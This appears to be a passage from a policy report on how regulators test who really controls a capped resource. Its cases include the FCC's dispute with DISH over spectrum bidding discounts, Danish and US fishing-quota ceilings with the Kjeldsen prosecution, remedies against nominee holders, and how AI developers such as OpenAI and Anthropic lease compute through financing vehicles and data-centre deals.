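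Either limit would probably make processors less willing to lend, and buyers who could borrow less would offer less for a licence. Lower prices would help newcomers whom richer bidders have priced out, but would hurt older fishermen, many of whom are counting on selling their business to pay for their retirement.

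## Tests of who really controls a holder

A processor that lends a fisherman money can end up deciding where he sells his crab without owning any of his business. To detect arrangements like this, a regulator has to find out who makes the decisions as well as who owns the shares.

Legal control is the formal right to run a company, which usually comes with more than half of the votes. Negative control is the power to block decisions without being able to make them. Suppose a skipper owns 60% of a company that holds fishing quota, and a processor owns the other 40%. The skipper has legal control. If the company needs the processor's consent to borrow money or lease out its quota, the processor has negative control over those decisions.

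De facto control is the power to run a company, regardless of who its registered shareholders are. A veto can give someone that power. If a skipper's company needs a loan to buy a boat and a processor can veto its borrowing, the processor can decide whether the company fishes.

The FCC, which licenses radio spectrum as well as television stations, spent 11 years in a dispute with DISH Network, a large telecommunications company, over the line between the two kinds of control. The case concerned a bidding discount for small businesses rather than a per-holder cap, but it raised the same question because the FCC had to decide whose revenue counted as a bidder's own.

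### Two new companies in a spectrum auction

The FCC's auction ran from November 2014 to January 2015 and covered 1,614 licences. Bidders with annual revenue below $15 million could get 25% off their winning bids, according to *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pillard, 2017), the first of two appeals court opinions on the case. The FCC counted the revenue of anyone with legal or de facto control of a bidder as part of the bidder's own. DISH had revenue of about $13 billion a year, so neither it nor any company it controlled could qualify.

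Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless were days old at the application deadline. They had no directors, officers or revenue, and DISH put up about 98% of the money for their winning bids, which together took 43.5% of the licences. The bids in the table come from RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*, the discounts from Next TV's *FCC Denies Dish-Related Bidding Credits*, and the other figures from Pillard's opinion.

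| | Northstar | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the application deadline | 8 days | 14 days |
| DISH's stake | 85% | 85% |
| Licences won | 345 | 357 |
| Winning bids | $7.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Discount claimed | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion |

DISH owned 85% of each company, so Alaska's 10-percent rule would have settled the matter. The FCC looked at control rather than ownership share, because small companies often need a large investor to afford spectrum. On paper, the owners of the other 15% managed the companies, and both companies described DISH's stake as non-controlling. *So What's This "Designated Entity" Thing*, a post on the telecoms policy blog Wetmachine, argues that DISH and its partners followed the letter of rules that the FCC had written to help small bidders raise capital.

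### What DISH's contracts allowed

DISH was also the companies' main lender and their manager. Under the management agreements, it would build their networks, market their services, keep their records and negotiate their contracts. To change managers, a company had to either prove a serious breach in arbitration or give 12 months' notice and repay billions of dollars at a higher rate of interest. Neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission, or borrow more than $25 million from anyone else.

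Each company's owners also had a put option, the right to make DISH buy them out on agreed terms. For 30 days at the end of the fifth year, they could use it to recover their investment with a guaranteed return, without having to repay the loans. The timing suited DISH because after five years a small bidder could sell to a large company without paying the FCC a penalty. Owners who did not sell had about two more years to repay the loans, and they would not yet have a national network to earn the money. DISH could block a sale to anyone else for ten years.

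An invented fishing company shows why such an option leaves little choice. Its owners invest €500,000, and a processor lends it €10 million to buy quota, interest-free and due in full after seven years. The company earns €800,000 a year, so it will have only €5.6 million when the loan falls due. The processor can veto other loans and any sale of the quota. At the end of year five, the owners may sell the company to the processor for their investment plus 10% a year, about €805,000, and the processor cancels the debt. They may legally refuse, but they will then probably lose their whole stake when the loan falls due two years later.

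The companies' bidding added to the FCC's suspicions. In round 238 of the auction, SNR withdrew a bid that had been winning since round 77 and became liable for an $11 million payment. In the next round, Northstar took the lead for the same licence with a bid $11 million lower. SNR's other owners lost money and Northstar's gained, while DISH, with an 85% stake in each company, neither lost nor gained.

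In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless. In its order, *Northstar Wireless, LLC, SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC, Applications for New Licenses* (2015), the FCC denied them the discount but did not accuse them of concealment, since they had disclosed their agreements with DISH. The companies bought some of the licences at full price and defaulted on the rest, which cost them $515.6 million in interim payments.

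### A second chance

The appeals court agreed in 2017 that DISH controlled the companies. It also found that the FCC had not warned them that it would deny them the chance to fix their contracts, a chance an earlier applicant had been given. The court sent the case back so that the companies could renegotiate with DISH.

By June 2018, DISH, Northstar and SNR had new contracts. According to Judge Millett's 2022 opinion in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, the second from the appeals court, the companies scrapped the management agreements and the limit on pay. They cut Northstar's and SNR's debts to DISH to $500 million each by converting the rest into preferred equity, shares whose fixed dividend is paid before any payment to ordinary shareholders. The put option could now be exercised in two 90-day windows. But the new contracts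 let DISH veto any lease of a spectrum licence "for any reason or no reason".

The FCC's main test of de facto control consists of six questions from its 1963 decision in *Intermountain Microwave*. The table gives the answers under both sets of contracts, as Pillard and Millett describe them.

| Question | Original contracts (2015 order) | Amended contracts (2020 order) |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls daily operations? | DISH, as manager of almost everything | Less clear: the management agreements had gone, but the companies had kept business plans made under DISH's supervision |
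| Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff? | Mostly DISH, which also had a veto over high salaries | The companies |
| Does the company have free use of its facilities? | No, because DISH chose the technology | Yes |
| Who covers the expenses? | DISH, and other lenders could provide only $25 million | DISH, which could veto large loans and did not have to lend enough for a network |
| Who receives the revenue and profits? | Probably only DISH, because its loans came first | Probably only DISH, because of its loans and an 8% dividend |
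| Who makes and carries out policy? | DISH, including on technology, timing and bids | DISH, because it could block loans and leases |

The FCC weighs the six answers together and does not need them all to agree. Some of its reasoning was weak. In 2017 the court called the finding on facilities "relatively thin", because small wireless companies usually have to use technology that works with their investor's. In 2022 the court said the FCC had wrongly claimed that the old business plans still bound the companies, since the plans had lapsed by 2020.

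The second finding therefore depended mostly on DISH's control over funding. The FCC generally lets an investor take part in six kinds of decision without treating it as in control: issuing shares, setting senior managers' pay, very large spending, taking on significant debt, selling major assets, and restructuring the company. DISH's veto over significant debt fell within this list. In a company with steady income, such a veto mainly protects the investor's money. But Northstar and SNR had no income and needed to build a national network, so DISH could stop them by refusing to lend or to let anyone else lend.

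The veto over leases was not on the list. It also undermined the companies' case, because their expert had named leasing as one way they could survive without selling to DISH. By 2020 neither company had tried to earn anything from its spectrum.

The companies also remained under pressure to sell. Their licences required them to offer a signal to 40% of the population in each area within six years. That deadline fell in 2021, when the second window for selling to DISH opened. If they missed it, they had to reach 75% by 2025 or lose the licences. The loans also fell due in 2025. A company that sold itself to anyone other than DISH would immediately owe DISH billions of dollars.

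Northstar had borrowed almost $2 billion more than SNR, yet after both companies converted debt into equity, each owed exactly $500 million. They argued that they had responded in the same way because the FCC had criticised them for the same things. That explains why both converted debt, but not why two independent businesses would arrive at the same figure.

The FCC refused the discount again in *In the Matter of Northstar Wireless, LLC, SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC* (2020), and the court upheld the decision in 2022. By then DISH had bought all but 3% of Northstar's common shares from the managing owners, and SNR's owners had exercised their right to sell. The FCC had predicted these sales, although losing the discount may also have made the owners more willing to sell. In May 2026 the FCC settled with Northstar, SNR, DISH and DISH's parent, EchoStar. The FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026)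 lists Northstar and SNR as subsidiaries of DISH.

### A list of powers in the Pacific groundfish fishery

The 2.7% cap in the Pacific groundfish trawl fishery covers quota that a holder owns or controls. Instead of weighing a whole relationship, the federal rules for the fishery list powers that amount to control. A person controls a company's quota if that person can do any of the following:

- direct any part of the company's business
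- replace the chief executive, most of the board or other managers, or limit what they do
- direct, delay or prevent a transfer of quota
- restrict the company's daily business or management policies, through the terms of a loan or in any other way
- restrict how the company uses its quota or where it sells the fish, again including through a loan

The rules apply whether the person has a right to do these things or simply does them. They also cover control by any other means.

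Banks and other lenders that take quota as security are exempt from parts of the definition. To qualify, they must regularly lend money, and neither they nor a company they belong to may be in the business of catching, processing or distributing fish. Canada makes a similar distinction when it decides which lenders may take over a licence after a default.

Under a list like this, DISH's veto over leases would have been enough on its own to show control, so the FCC would not have had to work out whether the companies could survive without income from leasing. An exemption for ordinary lenders would not have helped DISH, because it was in the same industry as the companies it lent to.

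Under the list, a company can also count as controlling a holder over whom it has very little control. Suppose a processor lends a fisherman $20,000 to repair an engine and requires him to sell it his catch until he repays the loan. He still decides when to fish, whom to hire and whether to sell his quota. But because the processor restricts where he sells his fish, it controls his quota under the rules, and that quota counts toward its 2.7% cap. This may be acceptable in a fishery where regulators want to protect small owner-operators, but it gives processors near the cap a reason to refuse useful loans.

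Pacific Choice Seafood lost the best-known enforcement case in 2020. One case can't show how often processors control quota through loans, or how often the agency notices it.

### How the tests compare

The table adds a simple majority test, like the one Iceland mainly relies on.

| Test | Can a company predict the result? | What the regulator has to establish | How a holder might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
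| Majority of shares or votes | Almost always | Who owns the shares and votes | Own 49%, or lend money instead |
| List of powers | Usually, except where the regulator relies on the catch-all | One power on the list | Keep the understanding out of the contract |
| Whole relationship | Only in clear cases | The combined effect of contracts and conduct | Give up the most obvious powers and keep those over money |

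The FCC's approach is the hardest of the three to defeat by careful drafting. Northstar's and SNR's original contracts promised them "unfettered use" of their equipment, but other clauses let DISH choose the technology. The amended contracts included a promise that DISH's vetoes would apply only as far as FCC precedent allowed. The FCC gave such promises little weight, and the court agreed that the actual terms of DISH's control mattered more. Icelandic competition law also tests for actual influence, and the FCC can look beyond the contracts when one television company runs another's station.

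This approach takes a lot of time and work. The FCC needed two orders and two appeals, and the court gave its final ruling more than seven years after the auction. It would have taken even more work if the FCC had had to prove that DISH was in control, but the applicants had to hand over their contracts and prove that they were independent. A fisheries agency looking for holders who have never applied for anything does not have that advantage.

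A test that lists the powers that count as control takes less work to apply, because an official who finds one of them, such as a veto over quota transfers, doesn't need to look further. It works best when agreements are in writing. If a processor tells a fisherman, without writing it down, that it will not renew his loan unless he sells to it, the rules cover the threat in principle, but the agency has to show what the processor did.

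A regulator could also combine the two approaches by presuming control whenever it finds a listed power and letting the holder rebut the presumption by showing that the power makes little practical difference. The processor in the engine example could easily show this, but DISH could not, because the companies needed to borrow or lease to stay in business. The holder would have to produce most of the evidence, and the regulator would need to conduct the more difficult inquiry only in disputed cases.

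### Whether a company can know in advance

An open-ended test can leave an honest company unable to tell whether it complies. SNR and Northstar (2018) complained to the Supreme Court that the FCC had offered "vague and scattered" guidance on de facto control. The appeals court had partly agreed, finding that there was considerable uncertainty at the time of the auction about how much control the rules would allow.

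DISH had taken clauses from the contracts of two small bidders, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, because both had received discounts from the FCC's Wireless Bureau, the staff office that handles spectrum licences. Each had a large investor with an 85% stake. Denali's investor could also veto salaries above $200,000 and limited Denali's outside loans to $5 million, a fifth of what DISH allowed.

The court held that these approvals did not bind the FCC, because each consisted of the single word "granted", with no reasons. It also found that similar clauses had put the earlier companies under less pressure. Denali needed only one licence, for the Chicago area. It had ten years before its first loan payment and 14 years to repay the whole loan, and its investor could refuse to buy it. Salmon's contract set a timetable for building its network and let Salmon hire someone else at the investor's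 expense if the work fell behind.

The strongest argument against relying on a list of approved clauses is that the same kind of clause can affect companies very differently. A $5 million borrowing limit may give a company that serves one city enough time to become profitable, but $25 million is very little for a company that has to build a national network and repay billions of dollars.

The complaint is less convincing about the put option. In 1994 the FCC published an example in which an investor lends a small company money on easy terms, with no payments due for six years. The company then gets one chance to sell its stake instead of repaying. The FCC warned that it might treat this as control. The court thought the example was materially identical to DISH's arrangement. Companies can probably learn more from such an example than from six general questions, because it shows how several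 ordinary terms combine.

Wetmachine's *DISH DE Debacle Part 2* discusses both the advantages and the drawbacks of case-by-case decisions like this one, and counts flexibility among the advantages. A regulator can keep much of that flexibility and reduce the uncertainty by reviewing contracts before they take effect. The FCC instead let bidders certify their own eligibility and submit detailed applications only after they had won. Bidders agreed to pay the full price if they turned out not to qualify.

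An earlier review would have been practical in this auction because only 70 bidders qualified, and the FCC would have had to examine only those that claimed a discount. The application deadline would also have had to be earlier, because the agency took about six months to decide on Northstar and SNR, and neither company was more than two weeks old when it applied.

An advance ruling can cover only what the regulator knows at the time. The FCC could have read the put options before the auction, but it could not have known that SNR would benefit Northstar by withdrawing a winning bid. A ruling should therefore lapse if the parties change their contracts or start to act as one business. The regulator should also publish its reasons, with confidential prices removed, so that other companies can see which facts mattered instead of just copying the clauses.

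Deciding what to do with contracts that fail is harder. The FCC told the court that if applicants could always renegotiate, they would have little reason to comply from the start. Canada's fisheries department has the same problem when it lets licence holders revise agreements that break its rules. Reviewing contracts before a resource is transferred reduces this problem, because an applicant that begins with harsh terms may run out of time to fix them and miss the auction. Northstar and SNR did not face that risk because they renegotiated three years after winning.

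## Finding hidden holders and punishing breaches

The FCC could read DISH's contracts, but a fisheries agency often has only a company's name on the quota register and a rumour that somebody else runs the company. To find out who does, the agency has to compare records that other offices keep for their own purposes.

### What each record can show

Suppose Anders owns as much quota as the law allows. Bo, who used to work on Anders's boat, then buys more quota through a company he owns. Anders lent Bo the money, has an option to buy the company, and decides where its boat fishes.

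| Record | What it shows about Bo's company | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share register | Bo owns all the shares | Anders's loan, option and instructions |
| Beneficial-ownership register | Bo again, unless the company reports that Anders controls it | False reports, and small stakes |
| Loan and option contracts | Anders's claim on the income and his right to buy | Unwritten promises, and contracts that nobody hands over |
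| Bank statements | Who paid for the quota and who receives the profits | Payments in cash or through a third company |
| Lists of directors | Anders's wife on the board of both companies | A director with no visible link who follows his instructions |

Bank statements are probably the best evidence, because a nominee is useful to Anders only if the profits reach him. If Bo's company earns €100,000 a year and pays Anders €95,000 in interest, boat rent and fees, Bo owns very little in practice. But an honest lender also collects interest, so the regulator has to compare the payments with market rates. It may also need grounds for suspicion before a bank will release the statements.

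Even an accurate register of company owners can omit the person using the quota. Open Ownership's *Using beneficial ownership information in fisheries governance* (2024), a briefing from a group that promotes ownership registers, gives the example of a company that leases half of its licence's quota to an outsider with his own boat. The register correctly lists the company's owner and the licence correctly lists the company, but the outsider appears on neither.

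Registers work better against holders who use several companies but do not hide their shares. In the UK, an investigation matched quota records with company ownership data and found that five of the country's richest families owned or controlled 29% of the quota. Another found that a single Chinese firm ran 17 trawlers in Ghana through nine local companies. However, according to Open Ownership, licensing agencies do not seem to use ownership data systematically, even in countries with a central register.

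### Clues in the Danish records

Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, looked for signs of hidden ownership in trades by 12 fishing companies (*Beretning om kvotekoncentrationen i dansk fiskeri*, 2017). Many of the companies were close to the quota ceilings and so had the most to gain from evading them. The auditors compared the fisheries ministry's records with the national ship and business registers, and checked whether the buyer's and seller's entries for each trade matched.

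The registered owner of one company held all of its shares but none of the votes, which had gone to another company. The shares had also been pledged as security under terms that normally deprive the borrower of control over them. The ministry had approved the company at three changes of ownership. When the auditors pointed out the pledge, the ministry asked the company's lawyer about it and accepted the answer that it had been registered by mistake. The police had already closed an investigation that included the company, partly because the ministry had told them that nobody had broken the fishing rules.

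Rigsrevisionen's auditors also examined the accounts of a pool, a group of fishers who lease quota to one another during the year. The accounts listed some transfers as between vessels with the same owner, but the ship register listed different owners. The pool explained that it used this label whenever it did not have to collect a payment. Rigsrevisionen thought this explanation did not remove the suspicion of hidden common ownership. Unrelated owners do not usually give each other quota for nothing, although they could have paid each other privately.

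Other documents had signatures that clearly did not belong to the person who should have signed. The ministry also had no deadline for reporting trades and no written rule about when they took effect, so a fisher could backdate a purchase to before a new ceiling applied.

None of this proves that a particular person was a nominee, and the auditors warned that their sample could not show how common breaches were. But a computer could have found some of these clues by comparing two public registers. The ministry instead processed about 10,000 quota trades a year largely by hand, for a fleet in which 119 vessels landed 90% of the catch.

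The ministry also did not know who all the owners were. Registered fishers had to own at least two-thirds of a fishing company, but the ministry had no right to demand the names of any other owners. Folketinget's *Lovforslag nr. L 52* (2017), a bill in the Danish parliament, addressed this gap from January 2018.

### Ownership registers in the US and EU in 2026

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, starting in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, and they do not have to name American owners. A federal agency that wants to know who owns or controls a Delaware company therefore has to ask the company or rely on its own disclosure rules, such as the yearly ownership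 lists for Alaskan crab quota.

EU countries still have registers, but the public can no longer freely search all of them. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down on privacy grounds the rule that had opened them to everyone. A 2024 directive guarantees access for anti-money-laundering authorities and for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Member states had until July 10, 2026, to adopt these access rules. A fisheries agency does not obviously qualify as an anti-money-laundering authority, so it may need a separate right of access in national law.

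These registers also use a high threshold, usually 25%. Someone who owns 20% of each of five quota companies may not appear as an owner of any of them, though Alaska's 10% rule would attribute all five companies' quota to that person. A regulator with a low attribution threshold therefore has to collect ownership information itself.

### Who has to prove the link

A regulator can reasonably expect an applicant for a benefit or an exemption to prove that it qualifies, as Northstar and SNR had to. But a regulator that wants to take quota from an existing holder normally has to prove the link, and in a criminal case prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof.

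Regulators can make their task easier by requiring declarations. Under a political agreement from December 2016, Danish fishers were to declare on their honour that they themselves controlled the fishing rights they owned. A declaration does not show who controls a company, and a nominee may sign one falsely. But it gives prosecutors another possible charge, because lying to a public authority can be an offence even if exceeding the cap is not.

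### The case against Henning Kjeldsen

That distinction mattered in what Maritimedanmark.dk's *Storfisker frikendt i Vestre Landsret* calls the largest criminal case in Danish commercial fishing. Prosecutors said that Henning Kjeldsen, one of the country's biggest quota holders, was the real owner of companies registered in other people's names, and that their quota, added to his own, put him over the legal ceilings. The charges covered transfers between August 2013 and September 2018.

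In December 2021 the district court in Holstebro convicted Kjeldsen and fined him DKK 54 million. It fined the other fishers between DKK 500,000 and DKK 4.7 million each and ordered the companies to give up more than DKK 100 million in profits. According to FiskerForum, it also fined a lawyer, an accountant and their companies between DKK 1 million and DKK 3 million for contributing to the violations.

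In November 2022 Landsretten, Denmark's Western High Court, acquitted all the defendants and cancelled the confiscations. It first considered whether the law allowed punishment even if the accusations were true. Under the Danish criminal code, a court may punish only an act that legislation makes punishable, or one entirely comparable to such an act.

A general clause in the fisheries order let courts fine anyone who broke the order's provisions, but it did not list which provisions it meant, so the judges turned to the wording of the quota rules. These rules made compliance a condition of registration, rather than simply forbidding a person to own too much. The authority was supposed to register a transfer only if it left no owner above a ceiling.

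If a purchase would take a fisher from 9% to 12% under a 10% ceiling, the authority was supposed to refuse to register it. If it registered the purchase anyway, it would order him to get back within the ceiling in three months, and he could legally fish the extra quota during that time. If he missed the deadline, he would lose the excess. He could be fined for ignoring the order, but the authorities had never sent one to Kjeldsen or the others over the holdings in the case.

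Other parts of the fisheries order described conduct as "forbidden" or "not allowed", which suggested that its drafters would have written an explicit ban if they had wanted one. The history of the quota rules also suggested that exceeding the ceilings was not meant to be a crime. A 2011 memo proposing the system discussed orders to sell and the loss of excess quota, but not criminal liability. In November 2015 the minister told parliament that exceeding the ceilings carried no fine and that none was needed. The notes to an October 2017 bill also said that a breach brought no criminal liability.

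The prosecution's best evidence was the notes to a November 2018 bill, which stated that existing rules allowed fines for exceeding the ceilings, and a 2019 memo to prosecutors in which the Danish Fisheries Agency supported this view. Landsretten did not consider either document decisive. Both were written after the last transfer in the case, so no one could hav​e relied on them at the time to learn what the law was.

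A new order issued on October 30, 2018, about six weeks after the last transfer, plainly prohibited any person or company from holding more than the ceiling. The court could not conclude, with the certainty criminal law requires, that the earlier rules had made exceeding the ceiling punishable. It found that most of the evidence suggested they had not.

This reasoning is convincing, since a fisher who read the minister's answer in 2015 would have had no reason to expect a fine. But the old rules were very lenient towards anyone who hid what they owned. The authority could order a sale only after it had discovered the excess, and only that order could have led to a fine, so a successful nominee arrangement prevented both.

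The High Court acquitted Kjeldsen without deciding who owned the companies, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the district court's finding that he had used proxies. Reports from before November 2022 that call him guilty refer to the district court's verdict, which the High Court overturned. The prosecution did not seek permission to appeal further.

FiskerForum reports that by then Kjeldsen had sold his quota and vessels, including one still under construction in Spain. Norway had also refused to let him set up a fishing business while the Danish case was open.

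About two years after the acquittal, the defendants asked the Holstebro court for compensation. Nordsøposten, a Danish regional news site, reported that Kjeldsen's company wanted DKK 49.7 million, about 46 million of it for legal costs. The court found that the criminal case had violated the defendants' human rights. It awarded the company DKK 7 million and Kjeldsen DKK 150,000, according to Maritimedanmark.dk's *Dom i sag om millionerstatninger til fiskere*. The court awarded six other men between DKK 30,000 and DKK 150,000 each. The prosecutor said he would consider an appeal.

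### What Denmark changed

The 2017 audit had already called the penalties weak and ineffective in practice. It described a fisher who held quota above a ceiling for more than three years because officials had wrongly approved the purchase. The auditors put his improper income at about DKK 2 million for 2015 and 2016 alone. After they found the error, the ministry said it would ask him to sell the quota.

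The ceilings had also failed to stop large holders from growing. According to Rigsrevisionen, the 16 largest owners of quota for herring, mackerel and industrial species (fish caught mainly for meal and oil) raised their combined share from 53% in 2012 to 66% in 2017. These figures come from the ministry's unreliable records, and the rise does not show that any holder broke the rules. In 2009 and 2014, the ministry changed how it calculated holdings, which let fishers buy more quota without exceeding the ceilings. This may partly explain the rise.

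In December 2018 the Danish parliament passed a law aimed at financial control over fishing quota holders. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af fiskeriloven* (2018) defines controlling influence as the ability to affect a person's or company's financial or operating decisions through financial dealings. The fisheries minister, Kjer Hansen (2018), explained in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* that quota linked to loans, guarantees or security would count proportionally toward the ceiling of whoever provided them.

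Suppose a fisher who owns 8% of the quota lends a neighbour 60% of the price of another 5%. If quota is attributed to the lender in proportion to the share of the price he financed, 3 percentage points count toward his total, which puts him at 11% and over a 10% ceiling, even if he gives the neighbour no instructions. Under the Pacific groundfish rules, the test would be whether the loan restricted the neighbour's business. If it did, the lender would control all of the neighbour's quota.

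The industry thought the Danish rule went too far. DPPO, which represents owners of vessels that catch herring and mackerel, commissioned an opinion from the law professor Erik Werlauff, who argued that the draft would treat nearly any financial tie between two fishers as control, and that the aim of the rules didn't require this. The ministry planned to exempt small dealings and certain types of transaction. With those exceptions, counting loans as control seems a reasonable response to nominees who have no money of their own, but it will also discourage some established fishers from helping newcomers.

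The Danish Fisheries Agency could also grant exemptions from the ceilings without clear criteria. New rules in December 2021 limited these exemptions to quota companies and guilds with no owner above a ceiling. Vessels that fish the quota of these companies and guilds must also land at least half of their catch locally. Rigsrevisionen (2022) closed its review of the reforms after the rules changed.

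### Benefits obtained by artificial means

Denmark needed a clear ban to punish someone. A government that only wants to withhold or recover a benefit can use a more general rule. Under EU farm law, for example, an applicant cannot receive a payment if it artificially created the conditions for receiving it, contrary to the aims of the subsidy.

The leading case is *Slancheva sila*, C-434/12, which the Court of Justice decided in 2013. A Bulgarian company had applied for rural development money to build a solar power plant. The paying agency refused because it thought the company's project was connected to similar projects by other applicants. The court said that a refusal on this ground requires two elements:

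- **Objective:** the circumstances show that the payment would not achieve the purpose of the scheme.
- **Subjective:** the evidence shows that the applicant created the conditions exclusively to obtain an advantage contrary to that purpose.

Suppose a scheme pays up to €200,000 to each new small business. A developer divides one solar plant among three companies and applies for €600,000. If the companies share a manager and a grid connection and could not operate separately, the scheme would be paying for one business three times, which satisfies the objective part. For the subjective part, the agency needs evidence of why the developer split the plant. Identical business plans written by the same consultant would help, as would an email explaining how to get round the limit.

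The court allowed national judges to consider legal, economic and personal links between applicants, along with signs of deliberate coordination. But an agency may not refuse payment just because the applicants are linked or one project depends on another. Two sisters with neighbouring farms can therefore share a grain store without losing a subsidy.

The word "exclusively" weakens the EU test, because many arrangements have a second purpose. Under that test, Boswell's lawyers could have argued that the Westhaven Trust was also meant to give employees a share of the land, and they might have won.

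The rule in *Slancheva sila* came from a 2011 regulation. Its successor, Article 62 of Regulation 2021/2116, no longer mentions the applicant's aim. It requires member states to deny any advantage under farm law if the conditions for it were created artificially, contrary to the objectives of that law. The applicant's aim may still matter, because EU courts use the same two elements, including the subjective one, in their wider doctrine on abuse of law.

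That doctrine is also why a general clause can be enough to recover money. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had collected export refunds for starch products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The Court of Justice held that having to repay the refunds is not a penalty, so it does not require the clear and unambiguous legal basis that a penalty does. A similar clause in Danish quota law might have let the state recover profits without first proving a crime. In the Kjeldsen case, the confiscations depended on the convictions, so they ended when the convictions were overturned.

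### How each remedy affects the incentive to evade

Evasion can remain profitable even if regulators take the whole gain from every evader they catch, because some are never caught. Suppose a holder uses a second company to keep 100 tonnes above the cap for four years. The excess earns €20,000 a year more than the holder would get by selling it, and the second company costs €5,000 a year, so the holder gains €60,000 over the four years. The regulator has a one-in-four chance of discovering the arrangement at the end of the fourth year.

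Selling the excess costs €10,000 in fees. The quota is worth €4,000 a tonne, and the holder's other 1,000 tonnes earn €500 a tonne each year. The table shows each remedy separately.

| Remedy | Cost to a holder who is caught | Average cost at one in four | Average result of evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to sell | €10,000 | €2,500 | €57,500 gain |
| Repayment of the extra earnings | €80,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 gain |
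| Fine of €150,000 | €150,000 | €37,500 | €22,500 gain |
| Forfeiture of the excess quota | €400,000 | €100,000 | €40,000 loss |
| Exclusion from fishing for a year | €500,000 | €125,000 | €65,000 loss |

An order to sell barely changes the calculation. It may not even reduce how much the holder fishes, because without a use cap the former owner can lease the same quota back. FSK, an association of Danish coastal fishers, raised this objection to Denmark's rules and cited a research institute's confirmation that such leasing was possible.

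Orders to sell are still the right response to some breaches. After Denmark merged several species into one quota in 2009, a fisher's share of the total could rise just because one species became more plentiful. Brim exceeded Iceland's ceiling in much the same way. Confiscating quota from these holders would punish them for a change they did not cause, so giving them a few months to sell seems fair.

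In the example, making evaders repay the extra €80,000 removes the reason to evade only if the chance of discovery is above 75%. Only one holder in four is caught, and the other three keep the money. Taking everything the excess earned, €200,000 over the four years, would still leave evaders €10,000 ahead on average. The regulator also has to work out what the quota earned, which is difficult if the profits went to the real owner as interest and fees.

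Legislators can make a fine as large as they choose. In the example, it has to exceed €240,000, which is four times the gain. The second company may have no money to pay a fine, so the law should also allow fines on the person behind it. Fining lawyers and accountants who knowingly set up such arrangements would make it more expensive for anyone to set up a second company. All these penalties need a rule that clearly forbids the conduct, as the Danish prosecutors discovered.

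Forfeiture is a penalty that rises with the quota's value, so legislators do not have to keep updating it. It also hurts a hidden owner who lent a nominee the money to buy the quota, because the nominee can no longer use the quota to repay him. But an honest bank with a claim on the same quota could also lose its security. A regulator could limit that damage by protecting lenders outside the industry and by reserving immediate forfeiture for holders who concealed their control. Holders who reported an excess themselves would get time to sell it, so those who might otherwise hide an excess would have good reason to disclose it.

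Exclusion affects the incentive most, but it puts crews out of work, which may make officials reluctant to use it. It also fails if the same person can return with a new company. South Australia tries to prevent this by extending a company's disqualification to each of its directors, although a hidden owner may not be a director. Open Ownership recommends extending such bans to beneficial owners. Nigeria's mining registry used ownership data to find people who owed licence fees and were applying again under different company names, and its revenue rose significantly.

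## How AI developers hold compute and what proposed caps would count

No public register lists who owns or uses the world's AI chips, whereas a fisheries agency that suspects a hidden owner can start from a quota register. The best public figures on AI chips are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from company disclosures, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres.

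According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, owned very little and rent nearly all the compute they use. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer, and that Anthropic came third.

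### From the chip to the developer

Up to five parties can have a claim on the same chip.

| Party | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the chips | Google, Amazon |
| Financing vehicle | Borrows money to buy chips and leases them out | The company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic |
| Data-centre operator | Provides the building, power and cooling | TeraWulf |
| Cloud provider | Runs the chips and sells computing time | Microsoft Azure |
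| Developer | Trains and runs AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic |

One company can play several of these parts. Google designs and owns chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own models.

A financing vehicle is a company that exists only to hold an asset and the debt that paid for it. According to Augment Pulse, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been raising about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. A register of chip owners would list the vehicle but not Anthropic, which uses the chips, or Broadcom, which bears much of the risk.

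Anthropic plans to lease more equipment in this way. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute. Its rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. The fund manager Macquarie (2026) announced a similar arrangement in August. Its funds and the Singaporean investor GIC will own a platform that builds data centres and leases them to Anthropic.

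### Who controls the Colossus data centres

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus and Colossus II data centres to train its Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since acquired xAI. The two sites together provide about a gigawatt of compute power, and at least two competing developers use them.

| Component | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Title | SpaceX for the data centres, Valor for the chips it leases to SpaceX |
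| Use | Anthropic for the capacity it rents, SpaceX for the rest |
| Income | SpaceX from the rent, each developer from its own models |
| Power to reassign capacity | SpaceX, after giving notice |

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering, states that SpaceX owns and operates both sites. But an xAI subsidiary leases chips for its data centres from Valor, an investment firm, in three deals worth about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Valor's head, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and its funds hold about 7.3% of SpaceX. A cap based on legal title would count those chips toward Valor, even though Valor trains no models.

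In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two sites. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. Either company could cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects if it needed to. At the time, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

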